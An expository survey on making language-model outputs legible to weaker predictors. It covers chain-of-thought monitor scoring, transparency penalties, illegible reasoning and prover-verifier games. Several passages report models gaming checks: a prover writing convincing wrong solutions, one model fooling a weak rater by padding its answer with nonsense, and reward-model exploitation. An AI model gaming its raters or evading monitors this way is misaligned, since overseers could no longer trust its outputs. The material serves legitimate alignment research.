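# Training AI models to be legible to human predictors, and what it costs in accuracy

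## What does it mean for a model to be legible to a predictor?

A language model is legible to a predictor, which may be a person or a weaker model, if the predictor can follow its outputs or reasoning well enough to use them. Legibility depends on the predictor, since a proof that a mathematician finds legible may be opaque to a schoolchild. Developers judge models mainly by whether their answers are right, but a smaller line of research also trains them to be easier to follow. This training can make models less accurate, and researchers call the lost accuracy the legibility tax. Measuring this tax requires first specifying what the predictor has to do, and researchers have given predictors quite different tasks.

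### How a reasoning model learns

A language model first learns from a very large amount of text, most of it written by humans. Developers then adjust it with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI did this for its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A simple program sets each answer's reward by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running the model's code against test cases. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm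 makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

This procedure can carry a model a long way from where it began. If the reward comes from a learned imitation of human preferences, the model may also come to exploit the imitation's errors. Developers therefore often subtract a charge for drift. In the form that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximises

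average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where the KL divergence measures how differently the two models spread probability over possible answers, and β sets the price of drifting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the intuition: the reference model has a style that is worth staying close to. How tightly the limit binds varies a lot. DeepSeek-AI set β at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training long reasoning, drops the term altogether, on the ground that a reasoning model has to move far from its start anyway. For legibility this is more than a technical detail, because the starting model learned from human text and staying near it presumably helps to keep the output readable.

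A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" and showed that a few worked examples in the prompt could elicit it and raise accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense problems. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training typically does not supervise the chain of thought directly. It shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to a rewarded answer, so the reward does not depend on whether anyone else can read the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning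 was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain.

### Four tasks for a predictor

The owner of a small firm might guess, before his bookkeeper opens the ledger, that she will enter a fuel receipt under travel. He might check her finished accounts for errors. If she has explained that anything under £50 goes to sundries, he might work out where she will put a £30 stapler. Or she might fall ill in March, and he would have to finish the year-end accounts from her half-done spreadsheet.

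Being able to predict, check or take over someone's work doesn't guarantee being able to do the others. If a bookkeeper enters every receipt under sundries, a colleague can predict her next entry perfectly, but the accounts are wrong. If she is excellent but keeps her working in a private shorthand, he can check her totals against the bank statement but still not know how to finish the job.

Each of these has a counterpart for language models. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls forecasting the output forward simulation. A person sees an input and an explanation, and has to name the model's output, whether or not that output is true. Such a test can mislead, because a predictor who can solve the problem will forecast a good model's answers without understanding the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) therefore balanced its test items between ones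 the model got right and ones it got wrong, so that guessing the true label would match the model's output only half the time.

Judging whether an output is correct requires a different property, checkability. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it with two conditions. Completeness requires that the model's solutions are correct and that the verifier, the paper's term for the predictor, accepts them. Soundness requires that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those that a model of the same family writes to fool it. Soundness is much harder to satisfy, because a verifier that accepts anything fluent satisfies completeness if the model is good, but fails soundness. Real verifiers only approximate the two conditions. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish checking a solution from explaining how the model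 reached it, and say that either is possible without the other.

Simulatability is about whether people can predict a model's answers on related inputs. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes, because all aquatic animals swim. The user should then expect a yes for starfish too, so if the model answers no, its explanation was misleading. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a good explanation is general, meaning it reveals something about unseen inputs, and precise, meaning what people infer from it matches what the model does. If an explanation implies nothing about an input, people can say so. The standard has to be looser still for open-ended outputs, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary from an explanation, though a reader may well predict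 that it will mention the opening ceremony.

Simulatability is similar to faithfulness but not identical. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes faithfulness as consistency between an explanation and the model's actual decision process, and uses simulatability to measure whether the explanation is useful to a reader. In the 2017 paper, "counterfactual simulation" means saying how an input would have to change to produce a different output, but most recent papers use the term differently.

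Finally, continuability is whether someone else can take over unfinished work. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, call it handoff robustness. By their definition, a strong model's partial solution is intelligible to a weaker model if the weaker one can take over, at least for a few steps, without derailing it. Their example is a proof that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n+1)/2. A strong model might open by defining a generating function, an infinite series whose coefficients are the numbers to be added. This opening is correct, but to continue from it, a collaborator has to know that multiplying the series by 1/(1 − x) turns its coefficients into running totals. Another opening announces a proof by induction and checks the case n = 1. The next step is then to add n + 1 to the formula and see whether the result is the same formula with n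 + 1 in place of n. Both openings can lead to valid proofs that an expert could check once they were finished, but many more people could continue from the second.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

A decade earlier, *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) drew a related distinction between two terms that roboticists had tended to treat as interchangeable. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it. The first inference runs from goal to action and the second from action to goal, and motion that makes one easier can make the other harder.

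*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses handwriting to distinguish predictable behavior from legible behavior. People who open a friend's diary expect the usual scrawl, which is predictable, rather than the legible handwriting the friend would use for another reader. The same distinction applies when someone reaches for one of two objects that are close together on a table. A hand that reaches straight for the object on the right moves as anyone would expect, but for much of the way it could be heading for either one. Swinging out to the right would reveal the target earlier, but the path would be odd.

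Dragan and Srinivasa turn both ideas into scores. A path's predictability falls exponentially as it uses more of whatever the observer expects the robot to minimise, such as distance. Its legibility is the probability that an observer would give to the true goal, averaged over the movement with extra weight on the early part. They recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human actor. Some viewers rated how well the motion matched the path they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The direct path matched expectations slightly better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The curved path did slightly better on a combined score for quick and correct guesses, with 6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would have earned 2.5.

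HERB was an exception to this pattern, because viewers found its curved path at least as predictable as the direct one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, each expected a different path for a different reason. One expected the robot to be more careful than a human, and another thought its hand was too big to fit past the other object. The formula had assumed one observer with one set of expectations. These answers are good evidence that even predictability depends on who is moving and who is watching, not only on the motion.

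*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) repeats the distinction and notes that the early curve is less efficient. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, applied it to reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. They call a policy legible if an observer can tell it apart from a set of other policies. In their grid world with three possible goals, the ordinary agent walks to a wall beside its goal and follows that wall. The legible agent chooses a wall that does not also lead to another goal.

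The terms have changed meaning in work on language models. Kirchner and colleagues mention the robotics sense of legibility, but they measure legibility as how well people judge whether a solution is correct. Forecasting a model's output corresponds to what roboticists call predictability. The roboticists' legibility is closest to reading a chain of thought to find out what the model is trying to do, which none of the four tasks quite covers. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a specified property of the model's behaviour this way.

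### Hard cases

If a model answers "yes" to every question, anyone who notices can forecast its answers without error. The model is also simulatable, since the explanation "I always answer yes" is both general and precise. In the roboticists' terms it is perfectly predictable but illegible, because it makes the same move whatever the goal. It fails on checkability, because completeness requires correct solutions, and on continuability, because the joint solution must be correct. Only these two of the four tasks require correctness. A worthless model can therefore score well on forecasting or simulatability, so a high score on either means little without an accuracy figure beside it.

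An explanation that merely states the answer, such as "The answer is B, because B is the correct option", lets a reader pass a forward simulation test because it contains the output the reader has to name. But it doesn't help the reader predict the model's answer to the next question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) controls for this by having the predictor guess the model's answer to a new question twice, first after seeing the original question and the model's answer to it, and then with the explanation added. The explanation gets credit only if the second guess is better, and one that merely states the answer should produce no improvement. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a similar control, comparing a simulator that reads the model's reasoning with one that sees only its answer. The reasoning can also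 make the simulator do worse, by leading it to a wrong guess it would not otherwise have made.

An answer can be checkable even if it comes without an explanation. For example, if a model is asked to factorise 8,633 and replies only "89 × 97", anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer.

The most awkward case comes from *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to describe their own behaviour. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb", and that states this rule openly. The model would refuse to help a student writing about the history of the atomic bomb, but would help someone who asked for a nerve agent. The rule is useless as a policy but excellent as an explanation, because it covers every possible request, is never wrong, and improves a predictor's guesses a great deal over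 seeing a single answer. None of the controls above catches this case, and none should, because nothing is wrong with the explanation. Pres and colleagues point out that such a rule is valuable to an auditor because it shows where the model will refuse too much and where too little. The fault is in the model's behaviour, which has to be tested separately.

### Scoring a monitor

Monitoring needs a separate score because a monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a hint in the prompt swayed the model's answer, and the two kinds of case are rarely equally common. Hase and Potts therefore use the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of two rates, the share of positive cases the monitor flags and the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) credits the measure to Kubat and colleagues and notes that it requires at least one case of each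 kind.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are true. A monitor that flags 90% of the true cases and clears 40% of the innocent ones gets 810 + 40 = 850 cases right, an accuracy of 85%. Its g-mean is √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60. The g-mean is less misleading here, because the monitor wrongly flags 60 of the 100 innocent cases. A monitor that flags everything would have an accuracy of 90% and a g-mean of zero. If only 100 of the 1,000 cases were true, the first monitor's accuracy would drop to 45% with the same two rates, but its g-mean would stay at 0.60.

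The balance between influenced and uninfluenced answers varies in experiments. On one set of questions in Hase and Potts's experiments, the hints used for training changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, 35% of the time, while the hints held out for testing changed them 16% of the time. A monitor that always reported "no influence" would therefore be 65% accurate on the training hints and 84% accurate on the test hints.

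Flagging cases at random can reach a g-mean of 0.50, so 0.60 is a modest result. The score also doesn't show whether a monitor's errors are mostly missed cases or false alarms. A monitor that catches 60% of true cases and clears 60% of innocent ones also scores 0.60, and the two monitors could suit very different uses. Korbak and colleagues note that a high rate of false alarms may be tolerable where it is easy to have the model try again.

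Some papers, including *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), report the square of the g-mean. On that scale, the monitor above scores 0.36 and random flagging scores at most 0.25. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model, independent of the monitor's abilities. That is hard to reconcile with its method, which computes the score from one particular monitor's verdicts. A more capable monitor could change the score even if the model stayed the same.

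## Why would a transparency penalty cost accuracy?

A transparency penalty lowers a model's reward when the predictor fails. In its simplest form, the training objective is to maximise

accuracy + λ × predictor success

where accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, and predictor success is the share of cases in which the predictor manages its task. The penalty weight λ is an exchange rate. At λ = 0.5, a developer would give up one point of accuracy for anything over two points of predictor success. Subtracting λ times the predictor's failure rate comes to the same thing, because the two versions differ only by a constant.

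Suppose training could produce any of four policies (versions of the trained model). The last four columns show each policy's total score at different penalty weights.

| Policy | Accuracy | Predictor success | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.950** | 1.050 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.885 | **1.055** | **1.65** | 3.35 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.695 | 0.885 | 1.55 | **3.45** |
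| D | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.905 | 1.035 | 1.49 | 2.79 |

B overtakes A at λ = 0.10/0.35 ≈ 0.29, where the gain of 0.35 in predictor success begins to outweigh the loss of 0.10 in accuracy. C overtakes B at λ = 0.20/0.10 = 2. A developer who raised λ from 0.3 to 1.9 would therefore see no change, but raising it past 2 would reduce accuracy by 20 points at once.

D never has the highest weighted score, although no other policy beats it on both measures. It outscores A only when λ is above 0.4 and B only when λ is below 0.2. If the developer sent four questions in seven to A and the other three to B, the predictor would succeed 65% of the time, as with D, but accuracy would be 85.7% instead of 84%. A policy that such a mixture beats can never have the highest weighted score.

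Setting a minimum gives a different answer. If the developer maximises accuracy subject to predictor success of at least 0.6, A fails the requirement and D is the most accurate of the rest. Someone who needs 60% and tries to get there by adjusting λ will jump from A straight to B, and lose 10 points of accuracy where 6 would have been enough. (A mixture of A and B would beat D here too, but the predictor would then have to deal with two models with different habits.)

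A is the most accurate policy available, so a perfect optimiser couldn't gain accuracy by moving away from it. The legibility tax would be zero only if some other policy were equally accurate and easier to follow. Real training doesn't find the best policy, so a penalty could raise accuracy by accident.

### Earlier penalties

Penalties of this kind predate reasoning models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one for small models such as decision trees, where training minimises the error rate plus λ times the model's size. At λ = 0.01, the model gets an extra rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

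A neural network has no rules to count, so Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) used tree regularisation in *Beyond Sparsity*. They trained a decision tree to copy the network's yes-or-no predictions, and penalised the network according to the average number of checks the tree needed to reach an answer. That number has no gradient for ordinary training to use, so they trained a second, small network to estimate it from the first one's weights. They wanted a doctor to be able to step through the tree by hand and arrive at the network's prediction.

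On records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, the penalised networks beat networks trained with two standard penalties by 0.05 to 0.1 AUC at equal tree length (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1). A sepsis specialist who read the trees also noticed that one of them gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of death, which would have been hard to spot in the network itself. But the AUC comparison was between simple models, so it doesn't show that networks can be made simple without losing accuracy. On one HIV task, predicting whether patients would keep taking their drugs, every method did poorly when the trees were short. The trees also agreed with their networks on only 81% to 93% of test cases. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) later allowed separate trees for separate kinds of input,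 for cases where a single tree fits badly.

Tree length is only a guess at what people find easy. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) instead showed volunteers a model and an input, and timed how long they took to work out the model's answer. The researchers first set a minimum accuracy, as in the example that selects D. To tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, they trained 500 decision trees, the best of which reached 100% accuracy, and considered only those with at least 95%. They then searched the remaining trees for the one people could simulate fastest, using a statistical model to choose which tree to test next.

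Participants' response times fell over ten rounds. On the mushroom data, the search ended at the tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths, but on the census data it ended at the tree with the fewest features. In simulations, the best model by one measure of simplicity could rank far down by another. A penalty on the wrong measure could therefore reduce accuracy without making the model much more legible. Response times were expensive to collect, though. Data from a pilot with online workers were too noisy to be worth the money, and the final participants were machine learning researchers.

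### The ceiling

The classic argument that predictability limits performance comes from chess. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that anyone who knew exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So whoever builds a program that plays better than any human has to give up predicting its exact moves.

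The same reasoning puts a number on the cost when the predictor has to name a model's answer in advance. Suppose the predictor can answer 60 questions out of 100, and the model can answer those 60 and 30 more. The model can be both right and predicted on at most 60 questions, because a predictor who could name the right answer to a 61st would have been able to answer it. If the model's 10 mistakes happen to be ones the predictor also makes, predictor success can reach 70. To get to 90, the model would have to replace 20 of its right answers with the predictor's wrong ones, and its own score would fall from 90 to 70. In general,

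accuracy + predictor success ≤ 1 + the predictor's own accuracy

because the predictor could always hand in its forecast as its own answer. Once a model reaches this limit, every further point of predictability costs a full point of accuracy. With λ below 1 that isn't worth doing. With λ above 1, a perfect optimiser would keep going until the model gave exactly the answers the predictor would have given, at which point there would be little reason to have the model.

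The limit applies only to predicting particular moves and answers. According to Arbital, as a chess program gets stronger, people become more confident that it will win, even as they become less sure of its next move. The limit also depends on the predictor's time and tools. A very patient person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and predict every move.

DeepSeek-AI started DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning without first training the model on human reasoning, for a related reason. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that copying human examples limits how well a model can perform and keeps it from exploring better ways of reasoning that people don't use. This hypothesis is about imitation, but rewarding a model for reasoning that people expect could have the same effect.

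A theorem also points the same way. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies a strong model that learns only from a weaker model's labels. Earlier experiments had found that the strong model often ends up better than its teacher. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the teacher's average squared error is 0.30 and the average squared difference between the two models' answers is 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result from predicting numbers to classification.

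This is an analogy to the ceiling and doesn't prove it, since none of these setups penalises the strong model for being hard to predict. But it suggests why penalising the model for surprising the predictor could reduce accuracy, because some surprises occur when the model is right and the predictor is wrong.

### Showing the predictor the work

The ceiling is much less of a problem if the predictor sees the model's work before doing its task. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, as with the factors of 8,633, so a reward for checkable solutions doesn't limit the model to answers the predictor could have found alone. An explanation can also help by teaching the predictor something. The last term in the inequality then becomes the predictor's accuracy with the explanation, which may be much higher.

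A correct proof may need ideas that can't be explained to the predictor at any reasonable length. The model may then do better to give a simpler solution that is right less often, or to skip steps and give up the predictor's approval. Kirchner and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy when they trained a model to write solutions for a weaker verifier.

Some good answers may also have no steps to show. Much of a strong Go player's skill is a feel, built over thousands of games, for which positions are promising. If she had to justify her moves aloud, she might choose the moves that were easiest to justify, and play worse. Or she might keep playing by feel and invent the justifications afterwards, in which case she would play as well as before but her explanations would be of little use. A language model under a transparency penalty could respond in either way, and only the first would reduce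 its accuracy. A small measured loss of accuracy is therefore a good result only if people also became better at predicting the model.

### Many good models

Rudin replies that transparency often doesn't reduce accuracy, and she calls it a myth that the two necessarily conflict. She is writing about systems that make predictions about credit, crime and health from tables of data. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess whether someone will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors as input. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences, and they were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 competition on credit risk, the organisers asked for a black box and a separate explanation of it. One team instead submitted a model that people could read directly and won a prize. Rudin reports no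 difference in performance between the two kinds of model.

Her explanation is that limited data can't single out one best model. Many models fit the data almost equally well but make different predictions, and statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. In the four-policy example, that model would be a fifth policy with A's accuracy of 0.90 and B's predictor success of 0.85. Any λ above zero would make it better than A, and the tax would be zero.

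Interpretability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and dropped false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

The argument about large sets may not carry over to every task that language models perform. Rudin presents it as a theory about what is likely, and admits that the simple model may be hard to find. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that if several different kinds of algorithm perform about equally well on a problem, a simple model probably can too. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) goes further and recommends interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions. By the 2021 rule of thumb, though, competition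 mathematics looks quite unlike credit scoring. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by more than 60 points through training, so this is not a task on which most methods perform about equally well.

The ceiling doesn't refute Rudin, because her reader has the entire model. Anyone with the three CORELS rules can work out what the model will predict, and so can predict arrests exactly as well as it does. Nobody can do this with the weights of a large language model. A reader has only the text the model writes, so the question is whether equally accurate models differ in how readable that text is. Results from DeepSeek's models weakly suggest that they do. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek-AI trained to be more readable than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 77.9% for R1-Zero. But R1 also had extra data and more stages of training, so the comparison can't isolate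 the effect of readability on accuracy.

### Less accurate but a better teammate

A loss of accuracy may also be worth accepting if a person makes the final decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled someone who sees a system's recommendation and its confidence, and either accepts it or solves the problem herself. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving the problem also costs her effort, which they write as λ, but k will do here to avoid confusion with the penalty weight. If she is right a share h of the time, and the system is right with probability p, then

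value of accepting = p − (1 − p)β

value of solving = h − (1 − h)β − k

and she should accept whenever p ≥ h − k/(1 + β). For someone who never errs, with k = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75, and every problem she solves earns 0.5.

Suppose a user gains one point for accepting a correct answer, loses one for accepting a wrong answer, and gains half a point for solving a case herself. One system is 95% sure of its answer in 40 cases out of 100 and 70% sure in the other 60. If its confidence is accurate, it gets 80 right. She accepts the first 40 answers, which earn 38 − 2 = 36 points, and solves the other 60 cases, which earn 30, for a total of 66. A second system is 95% sure in 60 cases and no better than a coin toss in the other 40, so it gets only 77 right. She accepts the first 60 answers, which earn 57 − 3 = 54 points, and solves the other 40 cases, which earn 20, for a total of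 74. The second system is less accurate but more useful to her because most of its errors are in cases she solves herself.

The logic is sound, but the experiments support it only weakly. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's payoff on two synthetic datasets and four real ones covering lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On a synthetic dataset designed to illustrate the problem, a linear classifier lost 16.5 points of accuracy, but the team's payoff from actual decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real datasets, that payoff fell by between 0.019 and 0.075 with both kinds of classifier.

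The reported improvements on real data are in expected utility, which counts the probability the classifier assigned to the right answer, whether or not its recommendation was right. On the credit-risk data, retraining the linear classifier raised expected utility by 0.013 but lowered the utility of the person's actual decisions. The retrained classifier had low confidence in every prediction, so the person had to solve every case herself and earned 0.5. She would have earned 0.575 with the original, more accurate classifier.

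Bansal and colleagues checked whether their training had missed better classifiers. They cut each real dataset down to two features and searched exhaustively for the highest actual payoff. The gains on test data were 0.007 for reoffending and 0.005 for hospital deaths, with small losses on the two credit datasets, which they attributed to overfitting. The person was simulated throughout and always followed the threshold rule. A less accurate system can serve a team better, but this evidence suggests the benefit in real tasks is tiny at best.

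### A readability reward in a major model

DeepSeek added a readability reward when training DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and tested how this affected accuracy. The reward was meant to stop the language mixing seen in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It equals the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. If 900 words of a 1,000-word chain are in English and English is the target, the reward is 0.9.

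DeepSeek-AI added this number to the reward, which gives the objective above with λ = 1 and a word count in place of the predictor. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a right answer with reasoning entirely in the wrong language still scores no lower than a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in English. The training algorithm also subtracts the group's average reward, so the language term has no effect on a question where all 16 answers are equally consistent in language.

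To measure the reward's effect on accuracy, DeepSeek-AI trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without the reward. This model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's data and also mixed languages. Its language consistency got steadily worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy in mathematics was comparable in both versions, and accuracy in coding was slightly lower with the reward.

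That is a small loss of accuracy, but keeping a chain of thought entirely in English is only a modest kind of legibility. The reasoning can still be impossible to follow, and the experiment didn't test whether readers understood it any better. The result also comes from a 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't settle how much the reward reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

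### Is illegible reasoning useful?

Training a model not to write unreadable passages should make it less accurate if those passages contain reasoning it couldn't do as well in plain language. If they are a harmless by-product, removing them should have almost no effect on accuracy.

Jose (2025) tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Ten were reasoning models, and all but the six Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning before returning to normal prose for the final answer. In one chain of thought about an organic chemistry problem, sentences about benzene gave way to fragments mentioning "Mom" and "Isaac". DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek-AI developed DeepSeek-R1, almost never wrote illegible text, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused it. Illegible text was more common late in a chain and on harder questions.

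Jose then cut off the reasoning of one model, QwQ, at the point where it became illegible, and made the model answer from what came before. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%. Jose takes this to mean that the illegible text is useful to the model. But the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later, and a model that has to stop early would probably do worse even if all its reasoning were legible.

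In another, more informative test, Jose sampled 100 answers from QwQ to every question and checked whether the more legible attempts at a question were more likely to be right. The average correlation between legibility and correctness was 0.061, close to zero. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, since hard questions would produce both more gibberish and more errors. The result suggests that illegible reasoning has no general advantage over legible reasoning. An advantage is still possible, because a model might become illegible mainly on attempts that are already going badly, which could hide a benefit.

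Reinforcement learning makes an entire successful answer more likely, including any words that contributed nothing to it. Odd phrases could persist because they appeared alongside good reasoning, or because the model has come to use them as cues for its next step. In either case, clear language could work equally well.

In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, Roger rewarded a model for illegible reasoning, which is the reverse of a transparency penalty despite the similar name. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems while another language model scored its reasoning, giving higher scores to reasoning that looked less like ordinary mathematics or English. Plain algebra scored 0, English with the vowels removed scored 0.41, and random characters scored 1.

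In one run the reward was (0.5 + illegibility) × correctness, so a correct answer with fully illegible reasoning would have earned three times as much as one with fully legible reasoning. The model kept writing normal mathematics and raised its illegibility rating slightly by repeating its last line. Two other runs rewarded illegibility even when the answer was wrong, and the model produced gibberish that hardly helped it solve the problems. In a fourth run, the model fooled a weak rater by putting a long stretch of nonsense before a readable solution. The longest runs lasted about 4,000 steps and a billion words or word fragments, and the model never learned to reason in a way that was both illegible and effective.

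*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, from January 2026, reports similar results with small models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers made the models sample less probable words during training, and in some runs gibberish spread through the reasoning while accuracy held steady or rose. But the working was still there. In a problem about saving for a phone, the model subtracted 240 from 800 and divided by 80, with stray symbols and scraps of Korean and Thai around the steps. When the researchers reversed the usual penalty for drift and rewarded the models for moving away from their starting point, many of them solved the problem normally and then added hundreds of meaningless characters.

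The researchers also tried to make the models compress their reasoning by rewarding short answers. When they gradually lowered the length target, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, and the remaining reasoning was mostly legible. Under a fixed limit of about 50 words or word fragments, a model stopped doing useful calculations and focused on hitting the limit exactly.

These experiments are consistent with the slight drop in accuracy that DeepSeek-AI found, and they make it less likely that the gibberish small models write encodes a better way of reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about large models. Inventing a private notation and learning to reason in it may take more ability than a model of this size has, and one reader of Roger's results guessed that the model was between 10 and 1,000 times too small. Reinforcement learning also rewards only what a model happens to try, so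 Roger's model may have failed because it never tried a useful code. A larger model with far more training would have more chances to find one.

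## How can a model be trained to write solutions that a weaker model can check?

A strong model can be rewarded whenever a weaker model accepts its solutions. Because the strong model could also earn that reward by writing wrong solutions that look right, the weaker model has to get better at catching them as training goes on. One line of research trains both models together, in a game where the strong model writes solutions and the weaker one judges them.

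### Provers and verifiers

The game is adapted from interactive proofs in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power, who may lie, tries to convince a verifier with very little computing power that the answer to a question is yes. The two conditions for checkability, completeness and soundness, come from these proofs. A proof system is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

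Suppose the verifier must decide whether a huge Sudoku puzzle has a solution. Finding one could take it years, but the prover can send a completed grid, and the verifier can quickly check its rows, columns and boxes. If the puzzle has no solution, every grid the prover could send breaks a rule.

People normally design such checking procedures by hand. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead had two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, learn one. They rewarded the verifier for right answers and the prover whenever the verifier answered yes, even if the right answer was no. The two networks therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

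In one of their tests, the verifier had to decide whether a small image made of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the image, so it depended on the prover to say where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

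Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected about 99% or more of the false ones. Another verifier, trained with a prover that argued only for true claims, accepted every false claim, presumably because its training had included none.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

These results depend on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders in which the prover commits, the verifier commits and the problem appears. They found that an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, is equivalent to a complete and sound proof system in only two of these orders. In both, the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem.

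If the prover committed first, its best strategy would be to send uninformative messages. The prover's loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the verifier gives to yes. Suppose half of all claims are true. If the prover's messages led the verifier to give yes a probability of 99% on true claims and 1% on false ones, the prover's average loss would be (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. If the prover sent the same message every time, the verifier's best response would be to give yes a probability of 50% on every claim, and the prover's loss would fall to 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this strategy flooding the zone, after the media tactic of putting out so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

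When the verifier commits to a rule first, the prover has to respond to that rule. If the rule is to accept only valid Sudoku grids, the prover does best by sending a valid grid whenever one exists. The verifier can then answer every question correctly, so no other rule would do better.

If the prover and verifier commit at the same time, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores every message and a prover that sends nothing useful, because neither can improve the outcome alone. A verifier that saw the problem before committing could commit to the right answer for that problem without learning how to check.

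Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn, which aims at the simultaneous equilibrium, because finding the verifier-first equilibrium directly often takes too much computation. They tested frozen verifiers to find out whether training had reached a verifier-first equilibrium anyway.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) proves that the guarantee also depends on limits that Anil and colleagues placed on the players' strategies. Without those limits, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. The paper restores the link between the two by scoring the players on the verifier's worst mistake on any problem, instead of the average mistake that Anil and colleagues used. The worst mistake is much harder to train for, since a finite set of training problems may not include the problem that causes it.

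### From yes-or-no questions to worked solutions

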